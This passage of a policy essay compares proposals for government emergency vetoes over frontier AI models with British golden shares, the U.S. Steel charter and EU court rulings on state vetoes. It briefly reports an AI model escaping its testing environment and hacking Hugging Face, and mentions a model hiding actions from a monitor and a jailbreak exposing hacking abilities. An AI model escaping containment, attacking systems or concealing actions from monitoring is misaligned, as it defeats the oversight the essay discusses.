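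This trigger comes too late for some dangers and very early for others. The Secretary could not act on good evidence that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because nothing would have happened yet. But the Secretary could act if a model hid one trivial action from a monitoring program, since the bill sets no minimum harm for concealment. The response must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent a nationwide shutdown over something trivial, though the company would have to comply before it could argue that the response was disproportionate.

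The sponsors had two recent events in mind. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic, and cites the OpenAI model that escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Yet it is doubtful that the bill covers either event. Nobody had reported damage from the Fable jailbreak on the scale the bill requires. Roll Call reported that the OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could invoke the bill's exclusion for structured testing. Homeland Security could reply that the test ended when the model got out.

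Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut these systems down. The poll shows support for making companies build a shutdown mechanism, but it gives little evidence about whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to be the one who uses it.

A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so without a court ruling a shutdown could last as long as the Secretary wanted.

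### Commerce and the 45-day order

The FRONTIER Act has much more careful rules for ending an order. The Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order after preliminarily determining that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time for that. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, which Lutnick did not give Anthropic in June. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria.

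If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and rule. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, so to keep the model offline the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times on fresh findings.

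Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, no court could hear a developer's challenge to a provisional order until a final order exists, unless the challenge claims that the law itself or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. Fable was back online after 18 days, so under this bill a shutdown of that length could begin and end before a court could hear any other challenge. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, no court could ever hear such a challenge. The Secretary would also have much of the control over the process for the first six weeks. The Secretary may pick the official who runs the hearing, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary who must advise on the order.

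The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of every order, with the reasons, within three days. The public would see only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and the Secretary could redact parts of these.

The trigger is looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The summary defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk of a disaster on the scale described earlier. The disaster itself therefore does not have to be near. A Secretary could reasonably find that a model presents such a risk today if it makes a deadly attack somewhat more likely next year.

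Another part of the definition would help a company in Anthropic's position. If the concern is that a model will help people make weapons, including cyber weapons, the help must be "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's tests, in which weaker public models found the same flaws as Fable, were useful mainly as publicity in June, but under this bill they would have been a direct answer to an order.

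Fines under the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would accumulate while a company refused to comply, whereas the EU caps its fines. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum would be $1.5 billion. The company would owe that much after 75 days under the AI Kill Switch Act, and after 150 days under the FRONTIER Act, assuming one violation a day. Only the FRONTIER Act would also punish individuals, with up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs someone else to do so. An executive who thought an order was unlawful would therefore risk prison by ignoring it before a court agreed.

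### Who tests, and who decides

The main dispute in the Senate talks is over who runs the safety tests. Stan reports that the draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. Klobuchar wants any deal to make developers work with government experts on testing. Cruz has described the subject more narrowly, as catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. If that became the bill's scope, it might not cover a jailbreak that exposed hacking abilities.

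Other senators have started with testing too. Mark Warner's July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing before public release. It defines a frontier model by what the model can do, and includes any model that someone could modify to perform dangerous tasks well, which matters for open-weight models because anybody can modify them. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would make the Energy Department run a programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

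OpenAI's proposed federal framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate a model before release, but would not let it block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the rule would bind developers only as far as the centre had the capacity to evaluate models on time. It also questions OpenAI's plan to build a new industry of private assessors, since there are so few frontier developers that a government team might be faster and more independent.

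Anthropic's framework relies even more on outside evaluators. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to publish regular risk reports and hire a qualified independent evaluator to review them. Anthropic also wants a legal power to block models because, it argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI is advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

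An agency could step in for four reasons: the developer skipped a required report or evaluation; it used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a stake in the result; it gave the evaluator too little time or access; or its own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

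Anthropic offers lawmakers several optional safeguards against overreach, including a rule that would forbid the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. This would stop an official from shutting down a company out of dislike. It would also in effect give the evaluator the veto, because the agency could punish a careless evaluation but not overrule a careful one that was wrong. Developers would hire the evaluators, and Anthropic admits that they might look for lenient ones. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones at random.

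Another safeguard would require the agency to go to court for any remedy. If a catastrophe looked imminent, the agency could impose a provisional remedy by itself, but the remedy would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Neither House bill requires a second body to ratify an order in this way. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who issues the provisional order also decides whether to make it final. Anthropic does not specify how long the period should be, and the length matters a good deal because a company can lose its customers in a month. The agency would regulate Anthropic, which therefore has an interest in narrow triggers, but requiring a judge to confirm an emergency order would protect its competitors and their customers equally well.

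### The case against any government holder

House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks the companies should make this decision themselves. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he told reporters in September, adding that if they wanted to slow down, they should. He was responding to alarming statements from people in the industry, and he warned that a moratorium on AI development would cost America its lead over China. An emergency order against one model is far narrower than a moratorium, but his concern still applies on a smaller scale, since every week that the best American model is offline gives foreign competitors time to catch up.

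A stronger argument against a government veto is that governments abuse such powers. An official who can stop a model for safety reasons can threaten to stop it for other reasons, and a company with billions of dollars at stake will usually give in before anyone finds out. A clear statute could make this worse. Lutnick's order had a weak legal basis, so Anthropic had at least some chance of winning in court. An order under a law written for this purpose would be much harder to overturn.

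Trump also opposes new laws on AI, but for a different reason. He called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, because the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. On that view, the government has a veto that the president uses as he sees fit.

The June order makes Johnson's position hard to defend, because officials can stop a model even if Congress passes nothing. A week after Fable went offline, the Institute for Law & AI reviewed an earlier draft of federal AI legislation and wrote that the incident showed the need to handle these risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". It opposed passing the draft unchanged, and wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers. In August, Warner and four other Democratic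 senators demanded answers from the administration about its standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

Self-regulation also has a gap that changing company charters can't close. OpenAI's committee can halt an OpenAI model but not one from Google or Anthropic. If one company holds back a model for safety and its rivals release similar ones, the danger remains and the cautious company loses sales. Republican Senator Thom Tillis told Roll Call that the industry should write its own rules first, but that companies that break them need to face some consequence. Congress could then put some of those rules into law.

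The worry that officials would abuse a veto deserves more weight, and a clause in the FRONTIER Act answers it better than anything else in these proposals. The clause would make the bill's procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other such action would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. The clause covers any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, so a company could argue that it also covers a phone call asking for a delay. The AI Kill Switch Act has no similar clause. If Congress passed only that bill, Homeland Security would gain a veto and Commerce would keep its export powers, so companies could face restrictions from either department.

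Even the FRONTIER Act's clause depends on the official's reason for acting. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence services. A future Secretary could cite the same risk, use export law again and deny that imminent catastrophe was a reason. A judge would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason, probably while the model was still offline.

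## What do golden shares show about vetoes held by named people?

A government can also get a veto by writing it into a company's own rules. It usually does this with a golden share, which lets its owner block certain company decisions however little money the owner has in the business. British ministers created dozens of golden shares from the early 1980s, and other governments copied the idea. The shares normally belong to a state or to a government post. The best-known exception, and the nearest thing to a working veto held by a named person, is in the charter U.S. Steel adopted in June 2025, which requires the consent of "Donald J. Trump" for a list of decisions.

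### One share worth a pound

A British company's charter, called its articles of association, sets out how directors and shareholders take decisions. Shareholders can normally change it by a 75% vote, but if there is a golden share, certain clauses can change only if its holder also agrees in writing. The Treasury minister Michael Jack listed the usual clauses in a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1996). Nobody could own more than 15% of the company, and the directors could cancel the votes attached to any shares above that limit. The holder could give up the golden share at any time for its face value, usually £1. In defence companies, extra clauses covered matters such as the chief executive's nationality and the sale of important assets. The golden share carried no vote at shareholders' meetings and gave ministers no say in daily business.

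The 15% limit worked as prior authorisation, so a minister who was ill, busy or undecided blocked a bid without doing anything.

Margaret Thatcher's government wanted golden shares to keep unwelcome buyers from taking over the state-owned companies it was selling to private investors. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study for the European Commission, puts the proportion of British privatised companies with a golden share at 90%. A Treasury letter of December 1987, in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, distinguishes shares that kept a company under British control permanently, for defence or strategic reasons, from those that protected a "fledgling industry" temporarily. Ministers expected to give up the temporary ones fairly soon, but the letter's author thought the exact date for the medical-products company Amersham was "essentially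 a political" question.

The holder of a golden share was always an office. A minister told Parliament that each share was held by, or on behalf of, the Secretary of State responsible for the industry (Hansard, 1995). When an MP asked whether the government had considered selling its golden share in the oil company Britoil to BP, the government replied that only a minister or the Treasury Solicitor, a senior government lawyer, could hold it (Hansard, 1990).

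### Bargaining over Britoil

When the British government sold the North Sea oil producer Britoil in 1982, the Energy Secretary, Nigel Lawson, gave its golden share unusually strong powers. If anyone bid for or acquired more than half of the ordinary shares, the golden share's holder could call a shareholders' meeting and outvote everyone else on any resolution, as Lawson explained in Hansard (1988). At the time of the sale, he told MPs that these powers would be "the most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government found unacceptable.

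On 18 December 1987 the Treasury announced that it intended to use its golden share in Britoil to stop any bidder from gaining control of the company's board. BP kept buying, and by 1 February 1988 it had a deal that would take its holding to nearly 54%. Lawson, who was now Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), then argued that he had only ever promised to prevent an "unacceptable" change of control, and that BP might prove acceptable after talks (Hansard, 1988).

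Three weeks later he announced the result (Hansard, 1988). BP promised to raise exploration spending in British waters from about £200 million for the two companies in 1988 to between £300 million and £325 million a year by 1990. It would run the combined business from Glasgow, and the takeover would not reduce the number of jobs in Glasgow and Aberdeen. In return, the government would not use its share as long as BP kept these promises. Lawson warned that if BP broke them, the government could use the share to replace Britoil's whole board.

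John Smith, who spoke for the opposition Labour party, called this a "pathetic exercise in window dressing" and thought BP had guessed correctly that the government would not stand by its own assurances. Alex Salmond, a Scottish nationalist MP, objected that the two companies had spent more on exploration in 1985 than BP was promising for 1990. Lawson replied that the oil price had collapsed in between.

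The government gave up the share in July 1990. The energy minister, Peter Morrison, said BP had kept its promises (Hansard, 1990): it employed 500 more people than in 1988 and had raised Britoil's reserves by 24.5%, against a promised 5%. Parliament's energy committee doubted that BP had honoured the spirit of its promises on jobs, and wanted the government to keep the share for the time being. The veto won concessions, but it is hard to say how many, because North Sea investment reached a record in 1990 and BP might have done much of the extra drilling anyway.

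### Waiving, blocking and letting lapse

Twenty months after the BP deal, another minister in the same government refused to bargain. The carmaker Jaguar had a golden share that was due to lapse on 31 December 1990. According to Hansard (1986), its purpose was to protect Jaguar from unwelcome bids in its "formative years". By the autumn of 1989, Ford and General Motors both wanted a stake. On 31 October the Trade Secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told MPs that he would lift the 15% limit on individual shareholdings if three-quarters of the shareholders voted for it. He argued that speculation about how he might use his veto was distorting everyone's decisions.

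Labour's Bryan Gould asked why Ridley had not used the share to get assurances from the bidders first. Ridley replied that the choice belonged to Jaguar's board and shareholders, and that the share would expire in 14 months, after which he would have no bargaining power (Hansard, 1989). Ford bought Jaguar for £1.6 billion. When asked in December, Ridley said he had received no assurances from Ford.

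Lawson could bargain with his share largely because it had no end date. An emergency order against an AI model could be weaker if it lapses after a fixed period, such as the FRONTIER Act's 45 days, because the company may prefer to wait. Waiting would cost the company more than it would cost a takeover bidder, though, since the model would earn nothing in the meantime.

Ministers did sometimes block a deal. In spring 1996 Southern Company, an American utility, was considering a bid of more than £8 billion for National Power, one of Britain's two big privatised generating companies. The Trade Secretary, Ian Lang, announced he would keep the golden shares in both companies because the electricity market was not yet fully competitive. Southern Company acknowledged in its *Release issued regarding National Power* (1996) that this blocked the transaction. The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden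 shares stuns generators* reported that National Power's shares fell 32p to 527p and that analysts could not understand Lang's reasoning.

Most of Britain's golden shares had ended by November 1998, when the government still held 20 of the 51 it had issued in privatisations, a minister told MPs in Hansard (1998). A later list in Hansard (2000) covers 32 that had expired or that ministers had given up, 22 of them in regional electricity and water companies. Neither answer shows how many of these shares ministers had ever used. The Independent's *Outlook* (1999) described the shares as rarely used in Britain, and claimed that the Treasury had at first struggled to remember how many it still had. The newspaper's total was 14, which doesn't match the official figures.

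A golden share could have an effect without anyone using it. The golden shares in the 12 regional electricity companies ended in March 1995, and within two years all but one of the companies had merged or had new owners. The first bidder announced its offer in December 1994, more than three months before the 15% limit ended. Oxera reasonably concludes that the limit had been deterring buyers.

It is less clear whether golden shares made companies perform worse. Oxera cites Boardman and Laurin's study of 99 privatised companies in several countries, which found that golden shares were associated with lower long-run returns for shareholders. Oxera's own comparison of six European companies with similar firms was inconclusive. Neither study tried to measure public benefits, which would be the main reason for a veto over dangerous AI.

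### Trump's name in a steel company's charter

The Japanese company Nippon Steel offered to buy U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion in late 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds in January 2025. Trump allowed it that June, on condition that the companies signed a National Security Agreement and U.S. Steel issued one "Class G" preferred share. Fortune (2025), citing a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported that U.S. Steel would need Trump's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, move production or jobs abroad, or close factories. The law firm Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* adds that the government may appoint one independent director.

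American governments had almost never done this. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. The president of the United Steelworkers union called the arrangement "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

The clause quoted by Spotlight PA (2025) names Donald Trump personally. It requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" for the listed decisions "at any time when Donald J. Trump is serving as President". At "any other time", those decisions need the consent of "the CMAs", the agreement's term for the Treasury and Commerce departments.

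The White House told reporters that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is". Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) reprints a CNBC story in which an official said future presidents could appoint someone to hold the share or take over the veto themselves. That reading is hard to support from the text. If the drafters had wanted to give the veto to every president, they could have written "the President", but they named one president and then two departments.

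A future president could come close to the White House's version by instructing the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and dismissing them if they refused, but the departments would still legally hold the veto. The difference would matter if the two secretaries disagreed, since the plural "CMAs" suggests that both must consent. It might also matter if the vice president were temporarily acting as president, for example while Trump was in hospital. Trump would arguably still be "serving as President", and the charter gives an acting president no right to consent.

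These words come from the June charter, which The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* identifies as the fifth version. In November 2025 Trump cited a sixth version in a letter naming a Commerce official as his designee. The letter supports both readings. Trump wrote "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold" the share, then in the next sentence described it as letting "the President" oversee the company.

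The clause therefore combines the two kinds of veto. Trump loses his veto on the day he stops being president, and the clause specifies a successor, whereas Jane Roe, the named individual in the first section's example, would keep hers after losing her job.

### Granite City

The first reported use of the golden share came in September 2025, three months after the sale, when U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, where about 800 people worked. Lutnick reportedly told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company dropped the plan. Fortune (2025) described the episode as a further step in government control over private industrial decisions, after the government took an $8.9 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel and agreed to take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from chips sold to China.

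The threat of a refusal was enough, as it had been with Britoil. But Lawson had to explain his bargain to MPs and put BP's letter in the House of Commons library, where anyone could check the terms. U.S. Steel's National Security Agreement is not public. The company reportedly planned to keep paying the workers, so it could have argued that it was not closing the plant, and outsiders could not have checked that argument against the agreement.

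The episode also shows that a security veto can reach beyond the concern that prompted it. Washington originally worried about a foreign company controlling an American steelmaker, but the veto's first target was a production decision at one Illinois plant. In his November letter, Trump justified this by tying national security to the continued operation of U.S. Steel's various American plants, a rationale that would cover almost any closure. Nine months after the Granite City veto, Lutnick signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline, again at Trump's direction. The same two men were therefore behind both vetoes, though one rested on a charter and the other on export law.

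### China's small stakes

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* noted the oddity of the United States creating its own golden share after a proposal to keep companies with Chinese ones off American stock exchanges. China introduced its golden shares, which it calls "special management shares", in 2013 and has used them mostly in internet and media businesses. A state investor typically buys about 1% of a subsidiary and gets rights far beyond the size of its stake, such as a board seat. In 2021, state investors took such a stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, reports that the state acquired golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent in 2023 and that these may be only the visible part of a wider network.

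Online platforms accepted the arrangement partly because they needed news licences to operate, so the state could offer a licence in exchange for a stake. The arrangement also gives the state continuous power, because a director who attends every board meeting can shape a product long before anyone needs to block it.

State funds and agencies hold China's golden shares, not named individuals, yet the Communist Party under Xi Jinping has used the shares to tighten its control over private technology companies. A law that gives a veto to an office instead of a named person could still leave it open to political use if that office answers only to the ruling party.

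### Is there a case for naming the holder?

Supporters of a named holder can point out that everyone can see who decides, and that a company can settle with that person without waiting for a committee. Nippon's purchase went from blocked to approved in five months, and the golden share gave Trump a concession to point to when he changed his policy.

Neither advantage probably depends on the name. Trump could have struck the same bargain with a clause that referred to "the President". Lawson was just as visible as Trump and had to answer hostile questions in the House of Commons three times in six weeks. British ministers were visible because Parliament could summon them, whereas nothing in U.S. Steel's charter requires Trump to explain a decision to anyone.

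Golden shares provide no evidence on whether naming the holder of a veto would protect them against dismissal. The British ones passed to each new minister, and Trump's lasts only as long as his presidency. A test would need a holder who kept the veto after losing a government job, and none of these governments has tried that.

The case against a named holder has more evidence behind it. Ridley disliked golden shares because they might force him to make "a choice which could be said to be partial" (Hansard, 1989). He held his shares through his office and could at least point to his department's advice. A holder named in the charter would find suspicions of partiality much harder to answer. Even if nobody offers Trump anything improper, Nippon's managers have a reason to please him on matters unrelated to steel as long as he alone decides whether a plant can close.

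Succession is less of a problem for the U.S. Steel clause than it would be for a veto held only by a named person, because the two departments take over automatically. But they will not automatically know what Trump agreed to. When responsibility for Britoil's share moved from the Treasury to the Energy Department in 1988, BP's promises were in a letter of 32 paragraphs. By 1990 Lawson had left the government and BP had a new chairman, but Morrison could still use the letter to judge whether BP had complied. An informal understanding between a company and one president would be much harder for a successor to enforce.

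The lack of a published standard is a problem whether a named person or an office holds the veto. The 1995 answer on British golden shares also stated that it was "not possible to define in advance" when ministers would use them, and this left the market confused by Lang's decision a year later. The law therefore has to set the standard separately, as the FRONTIER Act would. Golden shares offer no good reason to write an individual's name into a veto over AI models. An office with written and public terms can bargain just as fast, and its agreements are easier for the next holder to enforce.

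### Government stakes in AI companies

Trump raised the idea of state ownership a week before the order against Anthropic. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as possible targets. It also described a proposed Public Wealth Fund, to which OpenAI would donate shares, and noted that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In early July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was floating the idea of giving American sovereign funds a 5% stake in each leading AI company. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

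These proposals are mainly about sharing the money that AI makes. An ordinary 5% stake would give the government 5% of shareholder votes, and companies do not normally ask shareholders whether to release a model. The state would get a veto only if the company's charter or a separate agreement granted one. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes ownership mechanisms that redistribute AI's economic gains from those that strengthen public oversight.

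Combining a veto with a valuable stake could make the veto worse. A British golden share was worth £1, so the Treasury lost nothing on it when a minister blocked a deal. A government with 5% of OpenAI would lose money whenever it held back an OpenAI model and gain when it held back a competitor's. If the aim is to stop dangerous releases, a nominal share with a narrow list of consent rights is better than a valuable one.

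ECGI describes an Australian arrangement that comes closer to this. In 2025 the shipbuilder Austal gave the Australian government rights to information about its defence subsidiary, a veto over some of its decisions, and an option to buy the subsidiary if control of Austal changed. An AI company could likewise put its most capable models in a subsidiary and give a public body the right to see test results and block a release. That veto would bind only one company, as the powers of OpenAI's safety committee do.

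The executive branch could obtain such a clause without Congress if a company wanted something from the government. A developer whose models were offline, as Anthropic's were in June, might accept a golden share in exchange for getting them back online. The developer would then struggle to challenge a refusal in court, because it had agreed to the veto. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act should clarify whether its ban on other federal routes to a veto also covers an official who withholds consent as a shareholder.

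## When did the EU's top court accept a state veto?

In May 2003 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that Britain's golden share in the airport company BAA broke EU law. The European Commission had been taking governments to court over such shares for several years. France, Italy, Portugal and Spain also lost, as did Germany in 2007, but the court accepted Belgium's veto. The Belgian and French vetoes had a good deal in common, and the same judges ruled on both on 4 June 2002, so those two judgments are the best guide to what made a state veto acceptable.

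### Why investors could complain

The EU's treaties prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and between them and the rest of the world. A golden share can restrict that movement because buying enough shares to influence a company legally counts as moving capital, and investors may stay away if a minister can block the purchase or overrule the company's plans. In 1997 the Commission published its view that such a veto, even one that treated domestic and foreign investors alike, was lawful only if it followed objective, stable and public criteria, served an important public interest and was proportionate.

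The governments replied, reasonably, that the treaties leave each country free to decide on its own system of property ownership, so a state that may keep a whole company in public hands may also keep one share with a veto. The Court's Advocate General, a legal adviser who gives an opinion before the judges decide, was sympathetic. He concluded that golden shares do not in themselves break EU law as long as they don't discriminate against citizens of other member states, according to the Court of Justice's *According to Advocate General Damaso Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer, national regulations* (2001). The judges disagreed, holding that once a state had sold a company to private investors, it could not use its property system to justify the privileges it had kept.

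In each case the judges first asked whether the veto restricted the movement of capital. It did if it could put investors off, even if it treated them all the same. They then asked whether the state had a legitimate reason. Securing energy supplies in a crisis counted, but a government could invoke public security only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". Finally, the veto had to be able to achieve its purpose and restrict investors no more than necessary, and most governments lost on this test of proportionality.

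### Elf-Aquitaine and the Belgian gas network

When France privatised the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, a decree of December 1993 converted one of the state's ordinary shares into a golden share. Investors then needed the economy minister's approval to hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company's capital or votes. The minister could also block the sale of four subsidiaries, including those in Gabon and Congo, or their use as security for a loan. France defended these powers before the Court of Justice in *Commission v France* (2002). It argued that in a serious crisis it could secure its oil only by requisitioning Elf's reserves abroad, which would be possible only if the company's decision-makers stayed in France.

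Belgium's decrees of June 1994 gave the energy minister similar powers over a pipeline company, SNTC, and a gas company, Distrigaz. The Court of Justice described these powers in *Commission v Belgium* (2002). The companies had to notify the minister before selling, pledging or changing the use of pipelines or other strategic assets, and the minister then had 21 days to object. Two government representatives also sat on each board without a vote. If they thought a board decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to refer it to the minister, who had eight working days to annul it. Otherwise the decision became final.

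The Court accepted that both countries had a legitimate aim, and in both a minister held the veto by virtue of office. The cases differed in the terms of the veto. France's rule on shareholdings required prior authorisation, which the Court allows only if a milder system would not work, investors know the criteria in advance and they can go to court. The French decree's only criterion was a general reference to protecting the national interest, so investors had "no indication whatever" of the circumstances in which the minister would approve or refuse. In 1999 France had offered to require approval only where a purchase might disrupt oil supplies, but the Commission thought this inadequate and sued.

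The Court also struck down the French minister's right to oppose sales of the four subsidiaries, even though it was exercised after the fact, because nothing limited the minister's discretion. Portugal lost the same day. It had limited foreign stakes in privatised companies and required the finance minister's approval for holdings above 10%, according to the Court of Justice's press notice on the three judgments.

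In the Belgian case, the judges approved of a system in which the companies took their own decisions and the government had to act within strict deadlines to stop one. The veto covered only strategic assets and particular management decisions about them. The minister could intervene only if the aims of energy policy were under threat, had to give formal reasons, and faced effective review by a court. Belgium said that its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, could suspend or annul the minister's decision.

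The Commission had suggested alternatives to the Belgian veto, such as long-term supply planning or precise standards for gas companies. The judges doubted that planning alone would allow a rapid reaction, and thought that detailed standards might restrict companies more than a veto limited to specific situations. Supporters of an emergency veto over AI can likewise argue that it would restrict companies less than a rule requiring a licence for every model.

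Belgium's wording, however, was only a little more precise than France's. Its decree let the minister object to any sale that the minister considered harmful to "the national interest in the energy sector". The narrow list of assets and the short deadlines probably made up for this. The Court also had no record of use to examine, because Belgium had told the Commission in 1998 that it had never exercised these rights. The Court judged the written terms, along with Belgium's assurances that the minister had to give reasons and that courts could review the decisions, which the Commission did not contradict.

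### Time limits, private contracts and lists of dangers

Later governments tried other defences. Spain's was a time limit. Its 1995 law required official approval for mergers, break-ups and certain sales at five privatised companies, but only for ten years. In *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003), the Court of Justice rejected the public-interest defence for a tobacco company and a commercial bank because neither existed to provide a public service. The rules for the other three companies, in oil, electricity and telecoms, met that test but were disproportionate. Those companies could sue, but Spanish judges would have had no precise criteria for reviewing officials' decisions.

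The ten-year limit did not fix the fault either. An emergency order against an AI model that lapses after 45 days does much less harm than one with no end date, but on the Court's reasoning, its short duration would not make up for vague conditions for issuing it.

Britain's golden share in BAA gave ministers a say over winding up the company or selling an airport, and the company's articles contained the usual 15% limit on shareholdings. The government argued that these were private company rules that did not affect access to the market, and it chose not to offer a public-interest defence. The Court rejected the argument, so Britain lost without any examination of whether the veto was justified. An EU government that took a golden share in an AI developer could not avoid the Court's test by putting its veto in the company's articles.

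Germany's 1960 law on Volkswagen gave the state of Lower Saxony a veto through voting rules rather than a golden share. It capped any shareholder's votes at 20% and required a majority of more than 80% for important decisions, so Lower Saxony, with about a fifth of the shares, could block them alone. In October 2007 the Court held that this combination gave public authorities more influence than their investment normally would. Germany said the law protected workers and small shareholders, but did not show why that required these rules. It later repealed the cap but kept the 80% threshold, and in 2013 the Court accepted that this complied with its judgment.

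Italy's veto looked the most like Belgium's. The Court of Justice's *Commissione / Italia* (2009) concerned state powers over the energy groups ENI and Enel, Telecom Italia, and the defence company Finmeccanica. The economy minister had ten days to oppose a purchase of 5% or more of the votes, and could veto a merger, a break-up or a move abroad. Investors could challenge a decision in court within 60 days. A 2004 decree let the minister use these powers only in five kinds of emergency, including a serious danger to minimum fuel supplies, a threat to national defence and a health crisis.

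The Court still ruled against Italy. It saw no link between the list of dangers and the power to oppose share purchases, since buying a stake in an energy company does not by itself threaten the energy supply. The veto over mergers and break-ups was linked to those dangers, because such decisions could interrupt a public service, but the decree did not describe the specific circumstances in which the minister could use that veto. The judges added that a right to go to court was necessary but could not make up for criteria that were too vague.

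Italy's main defence, which drafters of an AI veto might also want to use, was that a government can't describe a threat precisely until a particular investor appears. At the hearing, its lawyers gave the examples of a bidder linked to a terrorist organisation and a foreign network operator that had caused supply crises in neighbouring countries. The judges replied that the decree mentioned neither. The examples undermine the defence, because officials who can describe such cases to a court can also write them into a decree. Drafters of an AI law could similarly specify a kind of event, such as a jailbreak that gives the public hacking abilities the developer had reserved for vetted partners, without predicting which model it will affect.

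On 30 June 2010 the Portuguese government used its veto to block a €7.15 billion offer from the Spanish company Telefónica for Portugal Telecom's stake in Vivo, a Brazilian mobile operator, although about 74% of shareholders had voted for the deal, according to RTTNews' *EU court rules Portuguese government's golden share in Portugal Telecom illegal*. Eight days later the Court ruled against the veto, finding the state's influence over the company disproportionate, Telecompaper's *EU court rules govt's golden shares in PT illegal* reported. Portuguese law did not specify when the state could use the veto, and the government had invoked public security without explaining the threat.

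By the end of July, Portugal Telecom had agreed to sell for €7.5 billion. The unlawful veto delayed the sale by four weeks, and Portugal Telecom received €350 million more, though Telefónica might have raised its offer anyway.

### Italy's golden power

Many European governments replaced golden shares with investment-screening laws, which let officials review the purchase of a sensitive company and block it or attach conditions. These laws cover whole sectors, so the state doesn't need a share in the company. A 2019 EU regulation sets minimum terms for national laws that screen investors from outside the EU. These laws must state the triggers and grounds for a review, set time limits, and let investors challenge the outcome. These terms are close to those Belgium met in 2002. The regulation also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that officials may consider.

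The Court's case law still applies to such screening. In 2023 it ruled that Hungary could not use its screening law to stop an EU-based company from buying a quarry business, because local supplies of gravel, sand and clay were not a fundamental interest of society.

Italy changed its system under pressure from the European Commission, whose *Free movement of capital* (2009) reminded it in November to comply with the judgment it had lost that March. The replacement, which Italians call the "golden power", took effect by decree in March 2012. *Italy new Golden Share rules* (2012), a note by the law firm White & Case, explains that the decree limited vetoes over changes of ownership to listed circumstances, such as a buyer with inadequate financial guarantees or links to undemocratic countries. Italy's lawyers had given the Court similar examples.

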